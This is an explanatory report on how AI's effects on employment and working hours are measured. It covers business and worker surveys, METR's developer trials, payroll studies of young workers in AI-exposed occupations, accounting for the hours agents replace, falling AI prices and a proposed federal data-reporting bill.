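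The share of establishments using AI rose from 4 percent in late 2023 to 25 percent by late 2026, a sixfold increase, but the survey's wording changed in between. Use grew by a factor of 2.5 under the old wording and by about half under the new wording, for a combined increase of less than fourfold.

Estimates of business AI use in 2025 vary even more between surveys, from 9 to 78 percent. The Census survey is at the low end, and a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey is at the high end. McKinsey asked managers whether their organization used AI in at least one business function, so a manager at a company with 50,000 employees could answer yes because of one team. Large organizations are also overrepresented in McKinsey's survey, while the Census Bureau samples all employers, most of which are small.

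Neither figure measures how much work AI does. Goldschlag gives several reasons why users are hard to count. Some people use software that contains AI without knowing it. Others use AI informally, and the share of tasks they give it varies greatly. The surveys count a firm where one person occasionally drafts emails with AI the same as a firm that has handed its whole claims department to agents.

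When the Census Bureau has asked firms about AI's effects on employment, more than 95 percent have reported none. The rest were split about evenly between increases and decreases. Of the firms that use AI, 44 percent said it assisted their workers, 10 percent said it replaced tasks, and 11 percent said it created tasks. Of the firms reporting that AI replaced tasks, 71 percent said it replaced only a small number.

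Based on these answers and the 18 percent usage rate measured in February 2026, about 1.8 percent of all firms would have replaced any tasks with AI, and about 0.5 percent would have replaced more than a few.

These percentages count firms, not workers. Suppose there are 95 shops with ten employees each and five corporations with 1,000 each. If only the corporations cut staff because of AI, 95 percent of firms will truthfully report no effect, but the corporations employ 84 percent of the workers. This difference matters because AI use is more common at large firms. The even split between increases and decreases also doesn't show how many jobs each group gained or lost.

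Employer surveys can also miss small savings. If AI saves a 20-person firm 2 percent of its working hours, that is 0.4 of a job, and the firm will probably still employ 20 people. A thousand such firms would have saved the hours of 400 people, and each would report no effect on employment.

The answers may also become less reliable over time. Goldschlag argues that firms can best judge AI's effects during the transition, when the link between cause and result is still visible. After a firm has reorganized its departments, bought new software and hired different people, its managers can hardly separate AI's contribution from the effects of those other changes.

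Yotzov and coauthors (2026) worked with the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and others to survey about 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. About 70 percent of the firms used AI, but more than 80 percent reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and reduce employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years.

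The executives' forecast amounts to seven fewer jobs per thousand employees over three years. In a separate survey, employees expected AI to increase employment by 0.5 percent. Executives know more about hiring plans, so their forecast deserves more weight, but it predates most of 2026's improvements in AI agents. Executives also seem to have limited experience with the tools, since they used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

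Firms have often overestimated the benefits of AI projects. Ivanova cites an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives in which only one in four AI projects had delivered the promised return, and 16 percent had spread across the whole company. Nearly two-thirds of the executives said the risk of falling behind led them to invest before they understood the value. But firms have underestimated their use of AI, which in late 2026 was 2.3 percentage points higher than they had predicted six months earlier.

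### Time saved, according to workers

Employees know better than executives how they spend their days. Bick, Blandin and Deming added questions about generative AI to a national survey of US workers. They asked people how long they used AI and how much longer the same work would have taken without it. The survey resembles the government's monthly household survey, and each of its three rounds in 2024 had between 2,500 and 5,000 respondents.

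Their estimates range from 4.1 to 6.3 percent of all working hours for time spent with AI, and from 1.4 to 2.2 percent for time saved. Comparing the two low estimates, or the two high ones, gives a saving of about 20 minutes per hour of AI use. Across 160 million workers with average hours, the savings would equal the work of 2.2 to 3.5 million people.

People who finish sooner can take on other tasks, as most Danish chatbot users said they did, so those millions are not lost jobs. The 2 percent average includes everyone who doesn't use AI, so regular users save much more time than that, while most of the workforce saves none.

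Unlike usage logs, Bick and coauthors' method covers all AI products and all of a person's working time. But it requires each respondent to imagine last week without AI. A translator who has used AI every day for two years may barely remember how long a page used to take. Pride in a new tool, or fear of being replaced by it, may also bias people's answers without their noticing.

### METR's trial of experienced developers

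In 2025 METR, the organization behind the time-horizon tests, compared such estimates with measured times. It recruited 16 experienced programmers who had been contributing to large open-source projects for about five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours on average. METR randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI. Most programmers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with the Claude models of early 2025.

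Random assignment solves the selection problem in firm studies. Programmers couldn't save the easy tasks for AI, so the tasks done without AI showed how long the AI-assisted tasks would have taken without it.

| | Change in time per task with AI |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast before the trial | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

A task that took two hours without AI took almost two hours and 23 minutes with it, but the programmers believed it had taken an hour and 36 minutes. An employer relying on these reports would have recorded 24 minutes saved per task when it had lost almost 23.

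The slowdown estimate is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of 2 to 39 percent. It also applies only to people who knew their own code very well and used tools that are now far out of date. A beginner in an unfamiliar project could have gained a lot from the same tools. The programmers' misjudgment is likely to apply more widely, since they had just done the work themselves and still thought AI had sped them up. A plausible explanation is that waiting for AI and reading its suggestions feels less tiring than writing code, so people think the work took less time than it did.

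Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents who received an AI assistant, and found that they resolved about 15 percent more problems per hour on average, according to veda.ng. The least experienced agents gained most. The estimate is based on the number of cases the agents closed, so it doesn't depend on how fast they thought they were working. The agents did the same kind of work as Klarna's assistant, but the AI helped them answer customers instead of answering alone.

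METR began repeating its experiment with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4 percent less, but both confidence intervals included zero. The original group's shift from slower to faster work with AI fits the progress in coding agents, though METR considered the estimates unreliable and thought they probably understated the time saved.

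Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, which was a problem for METR's trial. Between 30 and 50 percent told METR that they had held back some tasks because the trial might have randomly assigned them to do those tasks without AI. The tasks they held back were probably the ones where AI helped most, so the trial measured only the others. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged programmers who expected to lose a lot of time without AI. Some programmers ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

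## Employment comparisons between more and less exposed occupations

Payroll and household records show who had a job, and in which occupation, month by month, without relying on anyone's memory of working without AI or an employer's explanation for a layoff. They don't show who used AI, so economists rank occupations by AI exposure scores, usually split the ranking into five groups, and compare how employment in each group has changed since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The less exposed occupations serve as the counterfactual.

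Suppose jobs in exposed occupations fall from 100 to 95 while jobs in other occupations rise from 100 to 105. If the exposed occupations had grown at the same rate, they would also have 105 jobs, so their relative decline is 9.5 percent, although they lost only 5 percent of their jobs.

### The ADP payroll study

The best-known comparison, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), uses payroll records for millions of workers from ADP, which runs payroll for about one in six US workers. Between late 2022 and September 2025, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 6 percent, while employment of older workers in those occupations grew by 6 to 9 percent.

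These raw figures could reflect problems at particular employers. If software companies had a few bad years, for example, employment could fall among their young programmers and everyone else there. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared occupations within the same firm at the same time, which cancels out anything that affects the whole firm. They found that employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations had fallen 16 percent relative to that in less exposed ones. The gaps for other age groups were much smaller and not statistically significant.

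The August 2026 revision, with data through June, puts the employment gap for young workers at 19 percent, up from 15 percent a year earlier. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that since November 2022, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds had fallen by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grown by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

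The 16 percent figure excludes firm-wide changes and the 19 percent figure does not, so the two don't form a single series. When the researchers made the same adjustment with the newer data, the results were in the same direction but depended more on how they set up the calculation.

The pattern within exposed occupations fits AI as an explanation fairly well. Employment of young workers fell where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI, while employment was flat or rising where AI mostly assists. Employment also fell in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, which can be taught from a textbook. Employment of experienced workers rose in occupations that depend on practice. Base pay has changed much less than employment.

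Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these patterns descriptive and say they cannot tell how much of the gap AI caused. The gap shrinks when they account for education, so part of it may reflect a weak market for graduates. It is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys, mainly because of the education, health care and public administration sectors.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's monthly dashboard covers only firms that stayed with ADP for five years, about 25,000 of them. In November 2022 these firms had 4.6 million workers whose occupation the lab could identify.

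### Studies that find little change

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, uses the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that the Budget Lab has found little relationship between AI exposure and total employment. A follow-up that accounted for underlying differences between exposed and other occupations reached the same result. The Budget Lab has also tracked the mix of occupations, which it expects any important restructuring of the economy to change, and found nothing remarkable.

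*AI and Jobs* (Eckhardt and Goldschlag, 2025) examines several other measures of harm to workers. Between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.94 points in the least exposed fifth. Exposed workers were no more likely than before to leave the labor force or move to less exposed occupations. Industries with many exposed workers kept growing. Unemployment rose gradually among young workers and recent graduates, whether or not AI could do much of their work.

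Eckhardt and Goldschlag repeated the analysis with five exposure measures. With two of them, both based on language models' ratings of tasks, unemployment rose 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points more in the most exposed occupations than in others. They consider these differences very small and note that exposed workers earn more and have more education, so other factors could create or hide a gap. Their data also end before most of the progress in AI agents.

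Anthropic's economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory compared the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure with the 30 percent who had none. They found no systematic rise in unemployment in the more exposed group. However, the rate at which 22-to-25-year-olds started new jobs in exposed occupations fell 14 percent compared with 2022. This drop was barely statistically significant and did not appear among older workers. Young people who were not hired into these jobs may have stayed in their existing jobs, taken other work or gone back to school.

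These results conflict less with the ADP study than they seem to. Early-career workers made up 7.4 percent of the ADP sample, and workers in the two most exposed fifths of occupations made up 66 percent. If young workers were spread across occupations like everyone else, those in exposed occupations would be about 5 percent of the sample. An 11 percent fall in their number over three and a half years would equal about half a percent of all jobs, which a study of workers of all ages could easily miss.

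### Other explanations for the gap

The ADP study dates the start of the divergence to late 2022, when ChatGPT was new and few employers had reorganized work around it. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), two economists at Google, call this timeline implausible in *The Trouble with Timing*. Almost half of the drop had already happened by June 2023.

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) uses unemployment insurance records. In the most exposed occupations, the risk of unemployment started to rise in early 2022, well before ChatGPT's launch. It leveled off in the quarters after the launch, when an effect of ChatGPT should have made it rise faster.

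Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that by November 2022 exposed young workers had only returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position, and that the decline since then has taken them below it. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), they also find that the gap within firms became statistically visible only in 2024. That date fits an effect of AI better, but if it is right, much of the early drop the critics point to probably had other causes, and any effect of AI is smaller than 19 percent.

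In the household survey, the gap widened even later. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) compared 22-to-25-year-olds with 30-to-49-year-olds. Young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations were on average only 2 percent behind between November 2022 and June 2025, but 12 percent behind between July 2025 and September 2026.

A gap that opens in mid-2025 would fit the spread of AI agents better than the launch of a chatbot. But the survey could not have reliably detected a gap smaller than about 11 percent in the earlier period. The later estimate is also fragile, since it shrank from 12 percent to 2 percent when Meng and Chen weighted each combination of occupation and state equally instead of by number of workers.

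Interest rates are the main rival explanation. According to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026), the Federal Reserve raised rates by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023, and Iscenko and Curto Millet consider this the most plausible cause of the decline. Cautious employers usually stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, which hurts people looking for a first job. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) makes a similar argument about a "low-hire, low-fire" labor market. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* adds that employment of young adults has lagged at every level of education, including among people who would rarely have worked in exposed occupations.

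A general slump in hiring cannot explain the ADP gap by itself, because the study compares young people with other young people. If finding work becomes equally harder for 23-year-old cooks and programmers, the difference between them stays the same. Higher interest rates could help explain the gap only if they hurt exposed occupations more, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of that with the measure they used. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates had peaked.

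*You're (not) Hired*, the Census Bureau paper, estimates that interest rates could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment through mid-2025. Meng and Chen tried a similar test but found their measure of interest-rate sensitivity too weak to settle the question. A quarter seems a more defensible guess than none or all of the decline.

The effects of remote work are harder to separate from those of AI, because people can do most of the jobs that a language model can help with on a laptop at home. When staff work remotely, employers may be reluctant to hire beginners because nobody is in the office to train them. The gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues find remains after they control for remote work. That result does not refute Lambert and Schindler's explanation, which concerns the makeup of new hires and not total employment.

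### The same gap after earlier recessions

Meng and Chen's finding that is hardest to reconcile with the AI explanation comes from the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009 and their aftermaths, before such AI existed. They applied the current ranking of industries by exposure to language models to Census Bureau employment records by industry and state from those periods, and compared workers aged 22 to 24 with those aged 35 to 44.

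| Change in employment | 2001 recession and after | 2008–2009 recession and after | 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–24, exposed industries | −10% | −23% | −13% |
| Ages 22–24, other industries | +6% | −9% | +9% |
| Ages 35–44, exposed industries | −7% | −7% | +2% |
| Ages 35–44, other industries | −6% | −10% | +7% |
| Gap for young workers | −15% | −18% | −16% |

The last row compares young workers' employment in exposed and other industries, then subtracts the same comparison for older workers. In the latest period, employment in exposed industries fell relative to other industries by 20 percent among young workers and by 4 to 5 percent among older workers, leaving a gap of 16 percent.

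The employment gap between young people in more and less exposed industries is almost the same in all three periods. Young people in the industries that now rank as exposed also fell behind after both earlier recessions, for reasons unrelated to language models, so a gap of this size does not by itself show that AI caused it.

The rows above it show larger differences between the periods. After 2001 and 2008, older workers in exposed industries lost jobs too, while in the latest period their employment seems to have held steady or grown, and there was no recession. Meng and Chen measured the gap over 30 three-year windows between 2004 and 2019 that avoided the recession, and nearly all of the results fell between −8 and +9 percent. A gap of 16 percent without a recession is unusual, and it is the best evidence in these data that something new is happening.

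Even that argument is weaker when industries are compared only within the same broad sector. Meng and Chen randomly shuffled the exposure scores among industries in each sector, and about 12 percent of the shuffles produced a gap at least as large as the real one. The decline may therefore have as much to do with the sectors where young people work as with what AI can do in a particular industry.

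### What a null result rules out

If AI has saved little working time so far, even the worst case would produce only a small employment gap, which a study could miss. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, also by Meng and Chen, calculates the size of that worst-case gap. They use full conversion as the benchmark and the Budget Lab's comparison, re-estimated for early 2022 to early 2026, as their main example.

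The calculation starts with worker surveys by Bick and coauthors, in which each hour of work with AI saved 0.36 hours at the relevant dates. If employers used all of the saved time to reduce employment, an occupation that did 10 percent of its work with AI would lose about 3.6 percent of its jobs. Meng and Chen express this as a response of 0.36 log points per unit of AI work time. Log points are close to percentages only when changes are small. An occupation that did all of its work with AI would lose 0.36 log points, or about 30 percent of its jobs.

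The next step is to estimate how much more the exposed occupations use AI. Nobody surveys AI hours for every occupation, so the estimate is based on the assumption that hours rise in proportion to observed exposure. It implies that the share of working time spent using AI is about 12.8 percentage points higher in the more exposed group than in the comparison group.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Extra working time that exposed occupations spend with AI | 12.8 points |
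| Time saved per hour of work with AI | 0.36 hours |
| Employment gap under full conversion (12.8 × 0.36) | 4.6% |
| Largest employment gap the data allow | 5.0% |

In the household survey, employment grew 1.3 percent more in the exposed occupations than in the others. The 95 percent interval runs from 5.0 percent less to 7.6 percent more, which includes a shortfall of 4.6 percent. The data rule out only responses above 0.39 (5.0 divided by 12.8), so full conversion, which is 0.36, remains possible.

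The null result is therefore compatible with employers having cut jobs to match every hour saved. It is just as compatible with AI having increased employment in exposed occupations, and the central estimate is slightly closer to that outcome. Bharat Chandar's study, the second that Meng and Chen re-estimated, rules out even less, with a limit of 0.45 against a benchmark of 0.35.

The margin between 0.36 and 0.39 is small. In an earlier version of the calculation, one variant that removed the 2015–2019 trend excluded full conversion, but it used only 499 random simulations to find the interval. With almost two million simulations, the interval no longer excluded full conversion.

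The assumption about how steeply AI hours rise with exposure matters most. If they rose 10 percent more steeply than Meng and Chen assume, the main comparison would rule out full conversion. But the little direct evidence, which covers 22 broad groups of occupations, suggests that AI hours rose only about a quarter as steeply as assumed, and that estimate is very uncertain. In that case, exposed occupations would spend only about 3 percentage points more of their time with AI, and full conversion would eliminate about 1 percent of their jobs, far too few for the survey to detect.

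The calculation also assumes that every occupation responds to AI in the same way and that nothing else made the two groups diverge. It relies on workers' own estimates of time saved, which the programmers in METR's study got badly wrong. If the true saving were half as large, the effect of full conversion would also be half as large and even harder to rule out.

Unemployment is a less sensitive measure of displacement than employment. Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that they could detect a gap in unemployment of about one percentage point between exposed and unexposed workers. They say they would therefore see a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which unemployment among exposed workers doubled from 3 to 6 percent. This holds for a sudden wave of layoffs, but a slow decline in employment could be harder to detect.

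Meng and Chen model a decline in which exposed occupations lose jobs at a steady rate. They assume that a quarter of the lost jobs send someone into unemployment and 45 percent of unemployed people leave it each month, either for a new job or to stop looking. In a typical month, the extra unemployed would then equal less than 3 percent of the jobs lost so far. For the unemployment gap to average one point, the exposed occupations would have to be missing more than a third of their jobs on average over the period. A flat unemployment rate therefore rules out a crash, but it is very weak evidence against a hiring freeze.

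### Why losses can show before gains

These comparisons can also miss job creation. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* gives the example of a software company that uses AI to answer support tickets. The company already has a product, customers and a queue, so it can cut the human time per ticket almost at once. An entrepreneur who uses AI to write a new program still has to test it, win customers and build a business before hiring anyone. Until then, the only new work is the founder's own, which does not appear on any payroll.

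Between 1982 and 1998, as computers spread, new firms added an average of 2.78 million US jobs a year, while existing firms lost almost a million a year on net. These figures don't show that computers created the new jobs.

The paper's model suggests that a sudden 50 percent improvement in AI efficiency would immediately cut paid hours by 4.6 percent if existing products need time to expand their sales. If the same improvement were spread over seven years, paid hours would dip by only 0.23 percent after about four years and recover by year seven. If official statistics recorded the new work one to three years late, the measured loss would reach 0.6 to 1.0 percent, and hours would appear to recover between year eight and year twelve.

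Job flows show no effect of exposure so far. Across 72 industries, workplaces that existed in late 2022 had lost jobs equal to 13.6 percent of 2019 employment by early 2026, a pace no faster than in the preceding years. New workplaces added more jobs than these workplaces lost. The losses were slightly larger in the more exposed industries, but the difference was well within the margin of error. These results are consistent with either no effect or a small effect that has not yet fully appeared.

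The ADP dashboard is prone to this bias because it includes only firms that existed throughout the five years. It records the jobs that established firms cut but not the start-up jobs that replace them. The bias seems to have a limited effect on the gap among young workers, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap remains when they include firms that enter or leave the sample.

Some new work may be done by people who are not on a payroll. The number of US businesses without employees, mostly people working for themselves, grew by 1.56 million in 2024. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* multiplies that increase by these businesses' average receipts of $57,600 and divides by average annual pay of $68,300 per payroll job. The result is equivalent to about 1.3 million jobs, more than the 0.89 million added to private payrolls that year.

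This estimate is a worker-equivalent, like Klarna's 700 agents, and has similar weaknesses. Receipts differ from pay because a self-employed person has to cover expenses out of them, and a business in its first year probably earns less than average. Most of these businesses are part-time, as the paper acknowledges. Their number had also been growing by 2.7 percent a year for a decade. At that rate, about 0.8 million new ones would have appeared in 2024, which leaves an unusual increase equivalent to about 0.6 million jobs, and nobody has shown that AI caused that increase.

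### Why the gap is not a count of displaced workers

The employment gap between more and less exposed occupations can grow without anyone losing a job. Suppose 100 young people work in each group. Employers in the more exposed occupations then hire ten fewer graduates, and those ten find work in the less exposed occupations instead. The more exposed group now has 90 workers and the other has 110, a gap of 18 percent, although 200 young people still have jobs. The comparison counts each of those ten graduates twice, once as a loss in the more exposed group and once as a gain in the less exposed group.

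Meng and Chen's 12 percent gap for 2025 and 2026, which comes from the household survey, involves almost no change in the number of young people in exposed occupations. The gap arises because employment grew by 8 percent among young people in other occupations, while older workers did better in exposed occupations than elsewhere. Young people may have missed out on jobs in exposed occupations that would otherwise have existed.

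In the ADP sample, the number of young workers in exposed occupations fell by 11 percent. The 19 percent figure is the shortfall relative to the growth of less exposed occupations. If young workers in the sample were spread across occupations like everyone else, the fall would be about 25,000 jobs and the shortfall about 47,000. The shortfall includes positions that nobody ever held, and it is right only if exposed occupations would have grown by 10 percent without AI. Neither number extends to the whole country, because the firms in the sample are not representative.

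Even when jobs disappear, these data often can't show whether anyone was pushed out. The ADP records point mainly to reduced hiring, but in Meng and Chen's industry records, the share due to hiring depends on what counts as a hire. If every new job counts, including those that begin and end within the same quarter, reduced hiring accounts for about a fifth of the net decline and departures for the rest. If only people still employed at the end of the quarter count, reduced hiring accounts for more than 60 percent. The net decline is the same either way, because a job that starts in January and ends in February adds one hire and one departure.

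The gap can also understate displacement, because comparisons of occupations have the same missing intercept as comparisons of workplaces. If a company froze all recruitment to pay for AI, it would stop hiring trainees in the warehouse as well as in accounts, and the gap would not change.

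## Direct measures of the work AI agents do

Researchers can look for AI's effect on labor by comparing employment across occupations. They could also record what AI agents do and calculate how many hours of human work it replaces, but nobody does this for a whole economy yet. *The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) notes that no comparable worldwide data exist on which tasks people delegate to AI or how often they override it.

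### What the statistic would have to record

The definition of replaced hours translates into a formula:

replaced hours = (accepted tasks that a person would otherwise have done × human hours per task at equal quality) − human hours spent directing, checking and repairing

Suppose a company gives an agent 1,000 tasks a day, each of which would take an employee two hours. The company accepts 70 percent of the results, and its staff spend half an hour checking each attempt, including the failed ones. Without the agent, people would have done only 60 percent of the accepted tasks.

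| What the company counts | Hours a day | Workers, at 8 hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 attempts | 2,000 | 250 |
| The 700 accepted tasks | 1,400 | 175 |
| The 700 accepted tasks, minus 500 hours of checking | 900 | about 112 |
| The 420 accepted tasks that people would otherwise have done, minus 500 hours of checking | 340 | about 42 |

The company could truthfully announce that its agent attempts the work of 250 people, although it replaces the hours of 42. The figure of 42 depends heavily on the inputs. If an experienced employee needs only 90 minutes per task, it falls to 16. If people would have done only 36 percent of the accepted tasks without the agent, the agent saves no time, because checking its output takes as long as the work it replaces.

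The company could measure most of these inputs. Its systems record which results it accepted, but it should wait a few weeks before counting them in case a customer reopens a ticket or a programmer removes faulty code. It could estimate how long people take by timing employees on a small random sample of the tasks.

The share of the agent's tasks that people would otherwise have done is harder to measure. The company could delay giving the agent to some randomly chosen departments by a few months and count how many of the same kinds of tasks they do without it. A survey is cheaper but much less precise. In a survey of 1,106 employed US adults by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, one in five said AI now does work they once handed to a coworker or contractor. This shows that some AI work replaces human work, but not how many tasks or hours it replaces.

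### Exceptions and upkeep

Checking is only part of the human work that remains. *The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026) gives a fuller account of that work for the security, legal, cost and other reviews that a company's software projects pass through before approval. It includes cases the agent hands back to people, corrections, and upkeep of the agent itself. It also tracks hours that move to another department or a supplier, since moving work does not reduce it.

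The cases that go back to people are usually the hard ones. If 20 percent of cases take twice the average time, they account for 40 percent of the original hours. If those cases now take 50 percent longer, perhaps because staff first have to work out what the agent did, they use 60 percent of the original hours. An agent that handles 80 percent of the cases would then save at most 40 percent of the hours.

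Canale applies the account to an invented organization in which 140 full-time equivalents do the reviews. Agents handle about 77 percent of the cases in every scenario, but the remaining human work ranges from 44 to 169 full-time equivalents. At the low end, difficult cases take half as long as before and staff need little time to review the rest. At the high end, difficult cases take 50 percent longer, ordinary reviews need more attention, and corrections and upkeep add further hours. The scenarios rest on assumptions, not measurements, but they show that the share of cases an agent handles is not enough to determine whether it saves labor.

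Whether agents save labor also depends on the volume of work. In another of Canale's examples, a type of review done five times a month needs 120 hours of human work without agents and 174 hours with them, because 66 hours go to upkeep. With 95 such reviews a month, the same system would save 7 percent of the hours. A small firm could therefore end up with more work for its staff after buying the same agent that saves labor at a large firm.

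### Candidate units

Few employers will keep such complete accounts, so a national statistic would have to use something easier to collect. Four units are plausible.

| Unit | Who holds the records | How the figure can be inflated | How it drifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | AI providers and services that pass on requests | Agents reread old text or reason at length | New models use more or fewer tokens for the same task |
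| Agent-hours | AI providers and the companies that run the agents | Agents wait, run slowly or duplicate each other's work | Faster models finish the same work in fewer hours |
| AI spending relative to payroll | Customers' accounts and providers' invoices | Companies pay for failed runs and subscriptions that nobody uses | Prices fall, or customers switch to more expensive models |
| Accepted deliverables | Employers' ticket, code and document systems | Employers split up tasks or accept worse work | Agents move on to different, often harder tasks |

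Agent-hours are the easiest measure to convert into workers, so estimates based on chip supply use them. But if a new model works twice as fast, the same output takes half as many agent-hours, and the agent workforce would appear to shrink by half.

AI spending is a convenient measure because companies already track it and auditors check it. Dividing it by payroll makes firms of different sizes comparable, but the ratio also rises when a firm dismisses people for reasons unrelated to AI. A dollar of AI spending can also replace very different amounts of wages. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that an hour of debugging with GPT-5 cost between 1 and 20 percent of an engineer's pay. At those prices, AI spending equal to 1 percent of payroll could buy work worth 5 to 100 percent of payroll, before anyone checks the work.

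Accepted deliverables come closest to the formula, because they leave out failures and don't depend on how the agent produced the result. But someone has to decide what counts as one deliverable. In Canale's tests on invented projects, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 95 percent of the individual reviews but got every review right for only 77 percent of projects. The figures for DeepSeek v4.1 Flash were 74 and 25 percent. With DeepSeek, a company that counts reviews would report about three times the success rate of one that counts finished projects.

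Deliverables also can't be added across kinds of work without a common weight. Closing a refund request might take a person five minutes, while finishing a security review might take a week. The natural weight is the human time each deliverable would take, so a statistic based on deliverables would require regularly timing people doing the work. Those timings would get harder to collect once few people still did it by hand.

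### Falling prices

Prices of AI work fall so fast that spending can be a misleading measure of how much work AI does, even over a few months. *The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The estimate is based on the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill at different dates. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 model could answer 75 percent of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly for about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004, about 725 times less, according to *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026). *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) compares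 the trend to a $50,000 car that costs $296 two years later.

If those prices applied to office work, a company that spent $100,000 on AI every quarter could buy 13 times as much of the same work after a year. Another company that started with the same bill but wanted only the same amount of work would spend 92 percent less, under $8,000 a quarter, while its agents replaced as many hours as before.

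Other ways of measuring prices give very different answers.

| Estimate | What it follows | Change in price per year |
|---|---|---|
| Emberson and Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a fixed benchmark score | −92% |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price of a fixed benchmark score | −80 to −90% |
| Zhu, adjusted for quality | Price per token at constant model quality | −52% |
| Zhu, matched models | Price per token of the same model from month to month | −10% |
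| Zhu, per completed task | What the customer pays for a finished task | No longer falling |

*The Price of Progress* (2025) covers benchmarks in software engineering, knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses about 21,000 listed prices from 86 providers. Zhu calculates that the matched-model method, which statistical agencies apply to software, misses 87 percent of the fall in quality-adjusted prices. For some tasks, customers did not benefit from that fall, because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, increased tokens per task faster than the price per token fell.

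Much of the disagreement probably comes from which customers the estimates describe. A buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model gets most of the 13-fold fall in price, while one who always uses the newest model may pay the same per task and get better work. After a year, $100,000 a quarter could buy 13 times as much work as before or no more than before, and a statistician who saw only the invoices couldn't tell which.

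Correcting for prices is also difficult, because the corrections depend on benchmarks. When Zhu left out tests whose questions may have leaked into the models' training data, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the price index moved by 0.49 log points a year, two-thirds of the estimated fall of 0.73. Counting tokens avoids the need to correct for prices, but not for quality.

### Access to the records

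No single organization has all the information the formula needs. AI providers can see requests, tokens and session lengths across thousands of customers, but not what customers do with the results. Employers can find out how the results are used, but only by their own staff.

In April 2026, Senators Mark Warner and Ted Budd introduced S. 4476, the *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026*, which would let AI providers and their large customers send the Department of Labor aggregated figures on how people use AI. The figures would cover broad categories such as writing, coding and translation, divided by region and adult age group where feasible. The Bureau of Labor Statistics would run the program with the Census Bureau, and the department would publish a database and send Congress an annual summary.

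These data would supply little of what the formula requires. They count interactions, and an interaction could be a one-line question or an agent's full day of work. The bill calls for the distribution of interactions across categories, so if companies reported only percentages, coding could stay at 30 percent while total use grew tenfold. It doesn't call for data on how many results customers accepted, how much human time those results took, or whether a person would otherwise have done the work.

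Participation would be voluntary, and federal agencies could not hold a refusal against a company. The department also could not attribute published figures to any one company. If a large provider joined in the second year, the totals would jump, and outsiders could not distinguish the increase from growth in AI use. The data would be at least 91 days old, but a company's first submission would cover the two previous years, so trends would be visible sooner. The Senate bill also leaves out AI systems that a company builds mainly for its own use.

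The Foundation for American Innovation's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* (2025) proposes that a research hub the Department of Labor was planning sign agreements with AI developers and with payroll companies such as ADP, so that researchers could compare AI use with employment and pay in each occupation. It also proposes that the Census Bureau ask businesses about AI spending in its annual economic survey. Businesses would report their spending across all vendors, so switching vendors would not distort the total, though it would still need a price correction.

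Privacy limits how detailed these measures can be. Agents read contracts, medical files and source code, and a record of what an agent did for a law firm could reveal a client's affairs. S. 4476 bars companies from submitting personal data, employer-specific performance data and anything their contracts treat as confidential. If large customers usually insist on confidentiality terms, this rule could leave many of the uses that replace the most hours out of the data.

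Linking AI use to jobs by occupation protects individual firms, but it rules out the comparison between workers at the same firm that made the ADP study more convincing. A statistical agency could link the records internally and publish only totals. Statistics Denmark did something similar when it matched survey answers about chatbots to payroll records. Such a system would need legal authority over AI providers' data and the providers' consent to a format. S. 4476 provides only the format, through non-binding guidance on reporting.

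### AI companies' own research

Agents that work at AI companies need separate treatment, because their labor can speed up AI progress, including improvements to the next generation of agents. Public data would probably also miss them, because a company that uses an unreleased model in its own laboratory has no customers or invoices for that use and would have nothing to report under S. 4476.

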